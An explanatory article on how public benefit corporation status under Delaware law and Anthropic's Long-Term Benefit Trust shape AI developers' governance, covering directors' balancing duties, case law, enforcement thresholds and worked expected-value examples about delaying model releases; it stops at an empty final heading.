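# Public Benefit Corporations and Long-Term Benefit Trusts at AI Developers

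## What problem are these company structures meant to solve?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding document. Two leading AI developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), are Delaware PBCs. Each also gives power to a body that exists to serve the company's mission. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of its directors. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI.

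These structures respond to a worry about who gains from AI and who bears its risks. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, illustrates both. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. The company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the market valued the company at $1.75 trillion by the close of the first day. The prospectus, which describes the offering to investors, mentions concerns that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

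### Stockholders, directors and their duties

A corporation raises money by selling shares, and the people and funds that hold them are its stockholders. Stockholders have a claim on the profits but do not run the business. They elect directors, who form the board. The board appoints and supervises the chief executive and decides the largest questions, such as whether to sell the company. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. Shares can carry unequal votes, and a charter can create a special share that elects directors but has no claim on the profits. AI developers have used this freedom.

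Directors owe enforceable fiduciary duties of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty, which means not putting their own interests first. In a typical corporation, they owe these duties to the stockholders, who try to enforce them through votes and lawsuits, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess an informed, disinterested decision made in good faith, so even an ordinary board can usually spend money on safety or turn down a profitable but dangerous project.

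Directors have less discretion when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, he says, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a PBC might have had to consider more than the price.

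Stockholders also have limited liability, which means they can lose at most what they put in. Someone who bought one Anthropic share at $83 can lose only $83. If the company comes to owe more than it owns, its creditors cannot collect the rest from that stockholder's savings or house. This rule is useful because it lets strangers pool their money in a venture that none of them could supervise, without risking ruin through its mistakes. But it also caps investors' losses without capping their gains. That matters little to outsiders while the company can pay for any damage it does, but it matters a great deal when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

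### Why a bad risk can be good business

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Factory smoke is the usual example, since neither the factory nor its customers pay for the harm to the neighbors' health. AI has externalities too. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 AI risks that tracks who was harmed, and one of his examples is a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that about 30% of Anthropic's 240,000-word filing deals with risk. His complaint is that the filing presents harms to the public as possible costs to the company. Securities law requires this of a prospectus, and such harms do affect a company's accounts only to the extent that somebody can make the company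 pay for them.

A catastrophe could cause more damage than an AI company can pay for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) calls this AI's judgment-proof problem, using the legal term for a party that cannot pay all the damages it owes. The paper cites Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The pandemic figure is about nine times Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading, and that value would collapse if Anthropic caused a disaster. Limited liability would then prevent victims from recovering the rest from the company's owners.

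An invented example shows what follows. Suppose that releasing a new model earns a firm $10 billion for certain. The release also carries a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion in harm to outsiders, of which the firm could pay at most $500 billion. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives these expected values:

| | Certain gain | Expected loss | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | $10 billion | 1% of $500 billion = $5 billion | +$5 billion |
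| Outsiders | none | 1% of the unpaid $1,500 billion = $15 billion | −$15 billion |
| Firm and outsiders together | $10 billion | 1% of $2,000 billion = $20 billion | −$10 billion |

The firm gains, so a board that looks only to stockholders has reason to proceed with a release that leaves people as a whole worse off. If B is the gain, p the probability of disaster, H the harm and L the most the firm can pay, the firm profits in expectation whenever B is greater than p × L, but the firm and outsiders together profit only when B is greater than p × H. With the figures above, the firm gains if the chance of disaster is below 2%, while everyone together gains only if it is below 0.5%, so the firm's interest conflicts with the public's when the chance is between 0.5% and 2%.

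The same arithmetic applies to the firm's spending on precautions. A safeguard that cut the possible harm from $2 trillion to $1 trillion would save outsiders $10 billion in expectation but save the firm nothing, because a disaster would still cost it $500 billion. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would save $10 billion in expectation, but only $2.5 billion of that would go to the firm. Friedman calls this underdeterrence and argues that competition makes it worse, because a developer that moves money and computing power from capabilities to safety may fall behind a faster rival.

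The example counts the firm's earnings but leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, which for AI could be very large. The founders' letter on Anthropic's IPO page describes faster science and economic growth, and cures for major diseases coming within reach. If users of the imaginary model gained more than $10 billion beyond what they paid, the total would be positive, and holding the model back would leave the public worse off overall, though the people who gain may not be the people at risk. The example also counts deaths in dollars, but no payment can make up for a death. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If that is right, even a firm with unlimited money could not compensate for most of the expected harm.

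The 1% is also made up, and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a real figure, so only opinions are available. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event, and he reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the risk between 10% and 25%. Those are guesses about the whole technology, not any one release. Finally, the example includes only one firm. If a competitor would release a similar model a month later, holding back costs the firm its $10 billion and leaves much of the danger in place.

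### Duties and selection

Governments can address such a problem from outside the company, through regulation or by making firms pay for the harm they do. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) favors liability. Friedman doubts that regulators can keep pace with the technology. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes up a broader point from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, that no government can make companies bear every cost they impose on others, and that some harms are cheaper to avoid than to repair. For example, not burning coal is more efficient than scrubbing the pollution from the air afterwards. Anthropic's founders saw a similar gap in their own industry, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as the company's outside counsel. The founders thought that AI companies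 did not yet face the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies.

Where outside rules are weak, the decision rests with the board. A company can try to alter what its board will do either by changing what directors may or must consider, or by changing who chooses the directors.

The PBC form changes directors' duties. In the invented example, an ordinary board could approve the release based on the +$5 billion alone. A PBC's board would also have to consider the outsiders' −$15 billion, although the law does not say how much weight to give it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its IPO, gives the public benefit in its charter as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI completed its conversion to a PBC in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

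Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's foundation affect who chooses the directors. Directors who owe their seats to investors have reason to please them, whatever the charter says. Directors have less reason to please investors if the people who appoint them do not share in the profits.

The two changes support each other. Directors with new duties could give up profit for safety, but stockholders could still replace them for it unless the power to select directors also changed. A board chosen by new selectors might want to put the public first, but without new duties it would still owe stockholders what an ordinary corporation's board owes them, which would be awkward in a case like Twitter's. Both changes rely on the judgment of the people weighing the figures in the example, because the firm would still keep the $10 billion and could still pay for only a quarter of the harm.

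### The case for succeeding commercially, and the doubt

According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders started a profit-seeking company despite this worry because they believe it can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and commercialization. If rivals will release dangerous models anyway, a careful company can reduce the danger only by influencing how the whole industry behaves, and it has little influence without customers or advanced models.

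At the listing ceremony, Amodei promised both to pace development until the company is confident of its safety and to build an extraordinarily successful business. He expects other developers to adopt safer methods in what he calls a race to the top, according to 정 (2026), *앤트로픽 "AI 개발·배포 속도 조절하면서 성공하겠다"*, a report from South Korea. In an interview that Huamani quotes, he compared AI progress to a car that could go 200 miles an hour and said Anthropic's approach is to drive at 90 and spend the time working out how to do so safely. This approach assumes that a careful company at the front slows the others or makes them safer, but its presence might also push them to go faster by adding another strong competitor.

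A persistent worry is that commercial success, at first a means to a company's mission, will become its goal. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift, and they describe how it can happen in companies with many small stockholders. A bidder offers a high price for the company because it plans to raise profits by doing something harmful. Each stockholder may dislike the plan but sells anyway, knowing that one small holding will not decide the outcome. Boards expect such bids and adopt the harmful strategy themselves to keep control. The remedies Hart and Zingales suggest all take power from ordinary stockholders, which is roughly what the AI developers have done.

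*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that this will not be enough. It argues that the strongest pressure for profit at AI companies comes from employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future earnings and provide work or computing power the company cannot do without. The chapter's main evidence is a single episode, in which Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive days after the board fired him in November 2023. Its claim about Anthropic is a forecast.

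Others think the drift has already happened. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which critics issued in response to the IPO, accuses Anthropic of using its safety reputation to court investors while racing to build AI that improves itself. Hart signed it. The statement is a few sentences long and argues none of its charges in detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, went through the filing and concluded that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own. This is somewhat weaker evidence of drift than it looks, since a company selling shares has good reason to sound like a normal business.

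As long as safety helps sell the product, whether a company ultimately values safety or profit will make little difference to its decisions. In an Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly.

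## What does Delaware law ask of a public benefit corporation?

Delaware's rules for PBCs are in eight short sections of its General Corporation Law, 361 to 368, which appear in their current form in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. On matters those sections don't cover, a PBC follows the same law as any other Delaware corporation, and it may make as much money as it can. Legislators changed three other sections of the corporation law in the summer of 2026 but left the PBC rules alone, according to a summary by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

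### Purpose and balance

A company becomes a PBC through its charter, which must identify it as a PBC in the heading and name at least one specific public benefit for it to promote. Most other Delaware charters simply allow any lawful business. The Code defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on some group of people, organizations, communities or interests other than the stockholders as stockholders. Its examples include artistic, religious, medical and technological effects. Almost any worthy aim qualifies, even one unrelated to the harm the company is most likely to cause, so an AI developer could name support for local theater.

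Section 365(a) requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the interests of its stockholders, the interests of everyone materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. An AI developer's directors would therefore have to consider the people its models might hurt. The law does not rank these three interests or set a minimum for any of them.

Under Section 365(b), directors satisfy their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is very close to the business judgment rule, so a judge would not ask whether the board struck the right balance.

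Under the same section, directors owe no duty to outsiders because of the public benefit or the company's effects on them. A person harmed by a model cannot sue the board for giving her interests too little weight. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the board balances competing interests.

Section 365(c) gives directors two further protections. First, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would also do so in an ordinary corporation. A director who owns a lot of stock can therefore vote on whether to put the public's safety ahead of the stock price. Second, if directors without a conflict fail to balance properly, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter makes it so. Delaware lets a charter free directors from paying damages for many breaches of duty,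 but not for disloyalty or bad faith. In a company with such a charter, directors who balanced badly but honestly would owe no damages, though a court could still order the company to act differently.

The board must also report to stockholders at least every two years. The report must include the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board chooses the standards and makes the assessment itself, so a developer could, for instance, report how many safety tests it ran without saying whether any of them delayed a release.

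Many other states require more than Delaware does. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020) lists outside evaluations, a director or officer responsible for the public benefit, and public annual reports among their requirements. A Delaware company can adopt such measures through its charter or bylaws but does not have to.

### Getting in and out

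Delaware created the PBC in 2013 and at first made it hard for an existing company to become one. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, which took effect on August 1, 2013, required the approval of 90% of the outstanding shares of every class, including classes that normally had no vote. An investor with slightly more than a tenth of one class could block the change. Stockholders who had not voted for it could also demand an appraisal, in which a court sets the fair value of their shares and the company must buy them at that price. These rules protected investors in ordinary companies who did not want to own a PBC.

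The Delaware General Assembly has loosened the rules for PBCs twice. *Senate Bill 75* (2015) lowered the vote required to become a PBC to two thirds of the shares entitled to vote. It also removed appraisal rights at most companies with publicly traded shares and let PBCs leave the words "public benefit corporation" out of their names. *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2020) abolished the special votes and the special appraisal rights.

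| | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being a PBC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2013 | 90% of every class | Two thirds of every class |
| From 2015 | Two thirds of the voting stock | Two thirds of the voting stock |
| From 2020 | Majority of the voting stock | Majority of the voting stock |

The change requires a majority of all outstanding shares, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020), so an unvoted share in effect counts against it. Veeva Systems, a software company that went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013, converted to a public benefit corporation in 2021, the year after the last of these amendments.

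The amendments made it easier to give up PBC status as well as to adopt it. In 2013, holders of slightly more than a third of any class could block a company from leaving. Now leaving requires only a majority of the voting stock, so blocking it takes half. The board must first propose the charter amendment, so stockholders cannot end the status alone, but they can elect directors who will propose it. One AI developer, Elon Musk's xAI, has given up the benefit status it held under Nevada law. JD Supra's *2020 Delaware General Corporation Law* points out that the majority vote is only a default. A charter can require a larger one, and a company that wants its mission to outlast a change of ownership has good reason to do so.

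### What an ordinary board may already do

The PBC form is useful only to the extent that it allows or requires directors to do something they otherwise would not. Directors of ordinary corporations already have a good deal of freedom, which a case about Meta describes in detail.

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, sued Mark Zuckerberg and the other directors over harms he said the company had done to society for profit. He cited, for example, internal research that found that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. He argued that most of Meta's stockholders own shares in many companies and lose when one company damages the whole economy, so the directors had a duty to avoid such damage. Laster (2024), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in corporate disputes, dismissed the case in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. He held that directors owe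 their duties to stockholders as investors in the company they direct, and must try to maximize its value over the long term.

An ordinary board therefore owes stockholders no duty to prevent harm to outsiders for the outsiders' own sake. But because the board must create value for stockholders "over the long term", it has broad discretion to consider such harm. Laster wrote that directors can and should consider effects on society, since a company that makes itself a pariah will not create lasting value for its owners. Delaware courts have upheld a charitable gift because the directors rationally believed it would help the business. McRitchie complained that the $5 billion in safety spending cited by Meta's board was too little compared with the $44 billion the company spent buying back its own stock in 2021. An AI developer's board could similarly justify a large safety budget as a way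 to keep customers' trust and reduce the risk of lawsuits or harsher regulation.

Lawyers disagree about whether the board needs such a reason. According to Laster, directors may consider other people's interests only as a means to stockholders' long-term gain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees that nobody can compel a board to avoid externalities but finds the court's language too strict. It argues that Delaware does not require a board to maximize profit by causing harm it wants to avoid, and that stockholders who dislike the choice can vote the directors out. It adds that boards routinely adapt their strategies to investors' wider interests without objection.

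The dispute hardly matters for everyday decisions. A judge who applies the business judgment rule does not look for the directors' true motives, and a well-advised board will have recorded a business reason. But even an ordinary board may not knowingly break the law for profit. Under Delaware law, directors who do so breach their duty of loyalty, even when the violation earns more than the fine. Some economists have argued that a company should treat the fine as a price and pay it in such cases.

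### Where the freedom runs out

Directors lose much of this freedom when they sell the company. In 1985 the cosmetics maker Revlon was resisting a takeover by Pantry Pride. Revlon had exchanged some of its shares for notes, a form of debt, and the notes had fallen in value. Its board agreed to sell to the investment firm Forstmann Little for $57.25 a share. Pantry Pride had offered $56.25 and announced that it would top any bid Forstmann made. But Forstmann had promised to support the value of the notes, and the board gave it terms that cut the bidding short.

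The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. A board may look after creditors, workers or customers if doing so is rationally related to some benefit for stockholders. But once the board has decided to sell the company, those groups' goodwill can no longer help it as an independent business, and the directors become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price".

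Stavros Gadinis described a version of this problem to the Associated Press, using Twitter as his example. In it, the directors distrust Musk, but he has offered far more than their advisers think the company is worth. Delaware courts have let boards refuse a bid because they believed the company was worth more, even when some stockholders wanted to sell. Twitter's directors could not rely on that argument, given their advisers' valuation. Gadinis's conclusion that they had to sell may be slightly too strong, because Revlon's board had already chosen to sell, while Twitter's could have tried to keep the company independent. Still, Twitter's board would have had difficulty explaining how staying independent helped the stockholders.

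If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have given their real reason. Section 365 makes no exception for the sale of a company, so they would have had to consider how Musk's ownership would affect users and whatever public benefit the charter named. They could then have rejected the offer, or accepted it if they thought the premium was worth the risk. A court might look more closely at a refusal that also kept the directors in their jobs, since the statute protects only disinterested decisions.

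A board can also get into trouble by saying too openly that it cares little about profit. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, the classified advertising site, and had little interest in making more money from it. eBay, the online marketplace, bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and later began to compete with it. In 2008 the two men responded by staggering the directors' elections so that eBay could not elect a director on its own. They also offered new shares on terms that eBay declined, which cut its stake to 24.9%, and adopted a rights plan, or poison pill, which penalizes a stockholder who buys too many shares.

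Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* reports that the Court of Chancery upheld the staggered elections but canceled the share issue and the poison pill. The opinion, published by Delaware Courts, applied a different standard to each measure. The court reviewed the elections under the deferential business judgment rule. It reviewed the share issue most strictly because Newmark and Buckmaster were on both sides of the transaction. Because directors can misuse a pill to entrench themselves, the two men had to show that theirs was a reasonable means to a proper corporate objective.

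The founders said they were protecting craigslist's culture of public service. The court replied that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a poison pill to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Skadden's *The eBay Decision*, 2010). The word "openly" is important because the founders would have had a much better case if they had argued convincingly that free listings built a loyal audience and a more valuable company. The ruling concerned a pill used against another stockholder, so a court would not necessarily strike down an ordinary decision to charge less or test more. But it shows the danger of admitting that a policy is not for the stockholders' benefit when a judge has reason to look closely.

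### A six-month delay

For AI, decisions about when to release a model matter more than takeovers. Suppose a developer has a profitable model ready, and its safety staff want another six months of testing. As in the previous section's invented example, there is a 1% chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion, of which the firm could pay at most $500 billion. The extra testing would cut that chance to 0.5%, but the delay would lose the firm $4 billion in profit.

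| | Cost of delay | Expected saving from testing | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | $4 billion | 0.5% of $500 billion = $2.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| Outsiders | none | 0.5% of the unpaid $1,500 billion = $7.5 billion | +$7.5 billion |
| Firm and outsiders together | $4 billion | 0.5% of $2,000 billion = $10 billion | +$6 billion |

The board reads the test results, hears from staff who want to wait and staff who want to launch, and votes to delay. A stockholder sues over the lost profit.

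If the company is an ordinary corporation, the directors will probably win. The business judgment rule applies because they informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain. They can also argue that the delay serves the stockholders. The probabilities are guesses, and if testing cut the chance of disaster to 0.1% instead of 0.5%, it would save the firm an expected $4.5 billion, more than the delay costs. The figures also leave out the new regulation and lost customers that could follow even a much smaller accident. The rule exists to keep judges from deciding which guess is right, because they are in no position to know.

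The directors' position would be weaker if their minutes recorded that the delay would cost stockholders $1.5 billion and that they were choosing it purely for the public's sake. On the view in *McRitchie*, they would have breached their duties by treating outsiders' welfare as an end in itself, but on CLS Blue Sky Blog's view they would still be within their rights. A cautious lawyer would have them rewrite the minutes. That would get harder as the delay grew longer, because a board that shelved its best product indefinitely, with no prospect of profiting from its caution, would look more like craigslist's board.

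In a PBC, the frank minutes would be acceptable. The $7.5 billion belongs in the calculation because the company's conduct materially affects the people at risk, and preventing a disaster would fit a public benefit like the one in Anthropic's charter. The directors would still have to consider the stockholders' loss, but would not have to pretend it was a gain. Someone of ordinary, sound judgment could easily accept a $1.5 billion loss to spare others $7.5 billion.

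### The same board releases the model

Now suppose that the PBC's directors read the same file, hear the same arguments and vote to release the model at once. A release leaves the firm and outsiders together $6 billion worse off than a delay, but the table leaves out what users would lose by waiting. If six months without the model would cost users more than $6 billion, for example through slower medical research, then releasing it at once is better overall. The company affects users too, and section 365 does not require the board to put potential victims ahead of them.

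The directors could also argue that a rival will launch a similar model next month, so a delay would lose the $4 billion and do little to reduce the danger. They could say that the money will pay for safety research, or that a careful company does more good with customers than without them. Anthropic's founders have made that last argument for their whole company. A board could therefore use a charter that promises the responsible development of advanced AI to justify either delaying the model or launching it.

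A stockholder who challenged the release would have to show that the decision was uninformed, that the directors had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have made it. The board studied the evidence, and the directors' stock does not in itself give them a conflict. The third claim would be hard to make while respected competitors were releasing similar models. The statute therefore probably protects the release as well as the delay.

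| | Delay for six months | Release now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary corporation | Probably protected, if the board can link the delay to the company's long-term value | Protected |
| PBC | Protected, even if the board expects stockholders to lose | Probably protected, if the board has considered the risk to outsiders |

The protection has limits. A PBC board that refused to see the safety staff's results would not have made an informed decision, and a director with a side deal that depended on the launch would not be disinterested. A board whose records showed that it had considered only profit would have trouble showing that it had balanced profit against other interests. A judge might also conclude that a launch was so dangerous that no person of sound judgment would go ahead, but the statute sets no threshold, and a 1% risk that experts dispute is unlikely to be enough.

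The two kinds of company therefore differ mainly in what directors can openly say and must consider. That could still change some decisions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports Hart and Zingales's observation that boards believe they must maximize shareholder value and act accordingly even when no bidder threatens them. A director who wants to delay a release can argue for it more easily when nobody can reply that the law forbids it. Investors have notice of this too, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested before Anthropic's listing that its PBC status might lead some of them to pay less for the stock.

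Delaware law would allow a company to bind itself more tightly than the PBC statute requires. Laster said that founders who agreed with McRitchie could write a charter limiting the company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the wider economy. If the directors went beyond that purpose, a plaintiff could ask a court to declare their actions void. An AI developer could presumably use the same method to forbid the release of any model that had failed a specified safety test, and its board could not then set the ban aside by balancing it against other interests. Laster doubted that Delaware could impose strict limits on externalities, because companies could avoid them by incorporating in another state, and he thought regulation was the better tool. If regulators did require the extra six months of testing, the directors of an ordinary corporation and of a PBC would both have to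 comply, since neither may knowingly break the law for profit.

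## Who can enforce the duty to balance?

Only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance, and only if they own enough stock. Delaware created this type of corporation in 2013, but its courts did not publish a decision directly about the duty until July 2026, when they ruled for the directors.

### The ownership threshold

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, plaintiffs suing to enforce the duty to balance must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, they need either 2% or stock with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. The Delaware Code's earlier text, *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, so a smaller holder could have argued that she was free to sue in her own name. The 2020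 amendments extended the rule to every kind of lawsuit to enforce the duty.

Going public lowered Anthropic's threshold enormously. Private investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so 2% was then worth about $19 billion. At the offer price of $83, the company was worth a little over $1.4 trillion, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price At $83 Per Share*. That implies about 17 billion shares. (The $1.5 trillion that Inquisitr gives is a fully diluted figure, which also counts shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options.)

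| Threshold for Anthropic at $83 a share | Shares | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of the company | about 340 million | about $28 billion |
| $2 million of stock | 24,097 | $2 million |

The lower figure applies, so a plaintiff now needs about 1/14,000 of the stock that the 2% rule alone would require. Before the listing, only the largest investors could have met the test alone. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists Amazon and Google among the largest outside holders, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering. Now a pension fund, a charity or a well-paid employee could qualify, and so could 100 people together if each held $20,000 of stock. Non-voting shares count too, because section 367 refers to shares and not votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably could not meet the dollar test, because its Class T shares carry no economic rights and so have no obvious market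 value. However, it can replace directors instead of suing them.

A plaintiff must still meet the ordinary conditions for a derivative suit, including having owned stock when the events took place. Someone who reads about a dangerous release and buys $2 million of stock the next day is too late to challenge that release on the company's behalf. A group that wants to be able to sue over a future release has to buy stock before it happens. Because the group would still own the stock, its main costs would be lawyers' fees and the risk that the price falls.

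A stockholder with the minimum stake of $2 million would own about one 700,000th of Anthropic, and so would gain or lose little money from a lawsuit. If the suit forced the six-month delay in the previous section's example, which cost the firm $4 billion, this holder's share of the loss would be less than $6,000. Someone who sues for the sake of public safety would therefore lose very little as an investor. But if the directors had to pay the company $1 billion, the same holder would gain only about $1,400, far less than the cost of bringing the case. A court can order the company to pay the stockholder's lawyers if the suit benefits the company, but the company pays them nothing if they lose.

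People who own no stock can still sue the company under ordinary tort law if a model injures them, but only after the injury occurs.

### The first decided case

The 2026 decision concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Its loan agreements required it to have $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered $20 million. They already held about $109 million of MPower's debt and a quarter of its stock, and the deal would let them convert the debt into stock at $2.25 a share. A 2021 financing had valued the shares at $15.50. After the conversion, the funds would own nearly 85% of the company.

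MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no ties to the funds, and the committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser. Stockholders with more than half the shares wrote to object and ask for a vote. MPower's lawyer had also recommended a vote, and the chief executive agreed, but the committee approved the deal without one. Holders of nearly 30% of the stock then sued, easily meeting the 2% threshold.

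In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Nathan Cook (2026), a judge on the Court of Chancery, held that directors of a PBC have no duty to get the highest price when they sell control. This supports the previous section's reading of the Twitter example. Cook dismissed the case on the complaint, before anyone gathered evidence. He left open whether courts should review such a sale more strictly than other decisions, which would mean asking whether the directors' balance of the three interests was reasonable.

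Cook did not need to settle that question because section 365(b) protects informed and disinterested decisions. The plaintiffs admitted that the committee was disinterested. Their complaint that it had not looked hard enough for a better deal concerned only the stockholders' money. Cook wrote that to show a PBC's directors were uninformed, plaintiffs must plead facts suggesting that the directors failed to inform themselves about the three interests they have to balance. The plaintiffs raised the claim that the committee had done no balancing only in a later brief, and they offered no facts to support it.

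The most important part of the ruling for AI developers concerns the last limit in section 365(b), which withholds protection from a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook treated this limit as the old legal test for waste, which a plaintiff meets only if the company got essentially nothing for what it gave. MPower got money it badly needed, so there was no waste.

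Under the waste test, the dangerous release in the earlier example wastes nothing, because the firm earns $10 billion from it. The test compares what the company gives with what it gets, and leaves out the $15 billion expected loss to outsiders. On this reading, a court could hardly ever find that a profitable release failed the test, however badly it might hurt other people. A later court could read the words more broadly, because the MPower plaintiffs never argued the point and the decision comes from a trial court. A sensible person might well refuse to approve a profitable decision because of the danger to others.

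The case also shows what kind of complaint stockholders are likely to bring. The deal was going to cut the share of the company held by the plaintiffs and other existing holders from 74.5% to 15%, and the plaintiffs sued over the price. Nobody argued that the deal would be bad for the students MPower exists to serve. One case cannot establish a pattern, but investors have more reason to sue when they lose money than when strangers are put at risk.

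Some shareholders would sue for other reasons. James McRitchie, who sued Meta's directors over harm to the wider economy, lost because they owed him no duty to prevent it. In a PBC, he could at least point to a duty to consider the people the company affects, if he and the shareholders suing with him owned at least $2 million of its stock. Under the MPower ruling, he would also need facts about what the directors had failed to consider.

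### Getting the records

Those facts are mostly in the company's files. Cook faulted the MPower stockholders for not asking to see them under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets stockholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Section 367's ownership threshold does not appear to apply to such a request, because the request is not a suit to enforce the duty to balance.

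In March 2025 Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records through Senate Bill 21, partly to limit what Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) calls vexatious demands for records. Stockholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. They can normally get only formal documents, such as minutes of board meetings, materials the board received, and recent annual financial statements. A court can order more if the company did not keep proper minutes, or if the stockholder proves a compelling need for specific records. The company can also restrict how stockholders use the records, so a stockholder who finds something alarming may be unable to publish it.

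Under these limits, a stockholder in an AI developer can probably get a safety team's warning if it went to the board. If a manager stopped the warning before it reached the directors, which is more worrying, the warning is probably in emails and internal messages that the stockholder cannot normally see.

Board minutes can help either side. If they mention only stockholders, the plaintiffs have the kind of fact that the MPower plaintiffs lacked. To protect directors, Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise boards to show in their minutes and other papers that they considered each of the three interests. A judge who reads only the minutes would have trouble telling whether a board that followed this advice thought harder about outsiders or just added a paragraph about them to every decision.

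SB 21 also protects some transactions in which directors or controlling stockholders have a personal interest. Section 365(b) would not protect, for instance, a director of an AI developer who voted for a large order from a chip company he partly owned. Under SB 21, a committee of disinterested directors can protect such a deal by approving it in good faith, on an informed basis and without gross negligence. A court then cannot undo the deal or award damages against the directors, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026). Cook wrote that he would almost certainly have dismissed the MPower claim on this ground too.

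Stockholders challenged SB 21 under Delaware's constitution and lost in the state's Supreme Court on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The court held that the legislature could limit the Court of Chancery's power to grant relief as SB 21 does, and that the law could apply to claims that arose before it passed, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*. Hicks Johnson's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Statutory Safe Harbors for Conflict‑of‑Interest and Controller Transactions* reports that both questions concerned the protections for conflicted transactions in sections 1 and 3 of the bill. The limits on records remain in force, but the court did not rule on them here.

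### What a court could order

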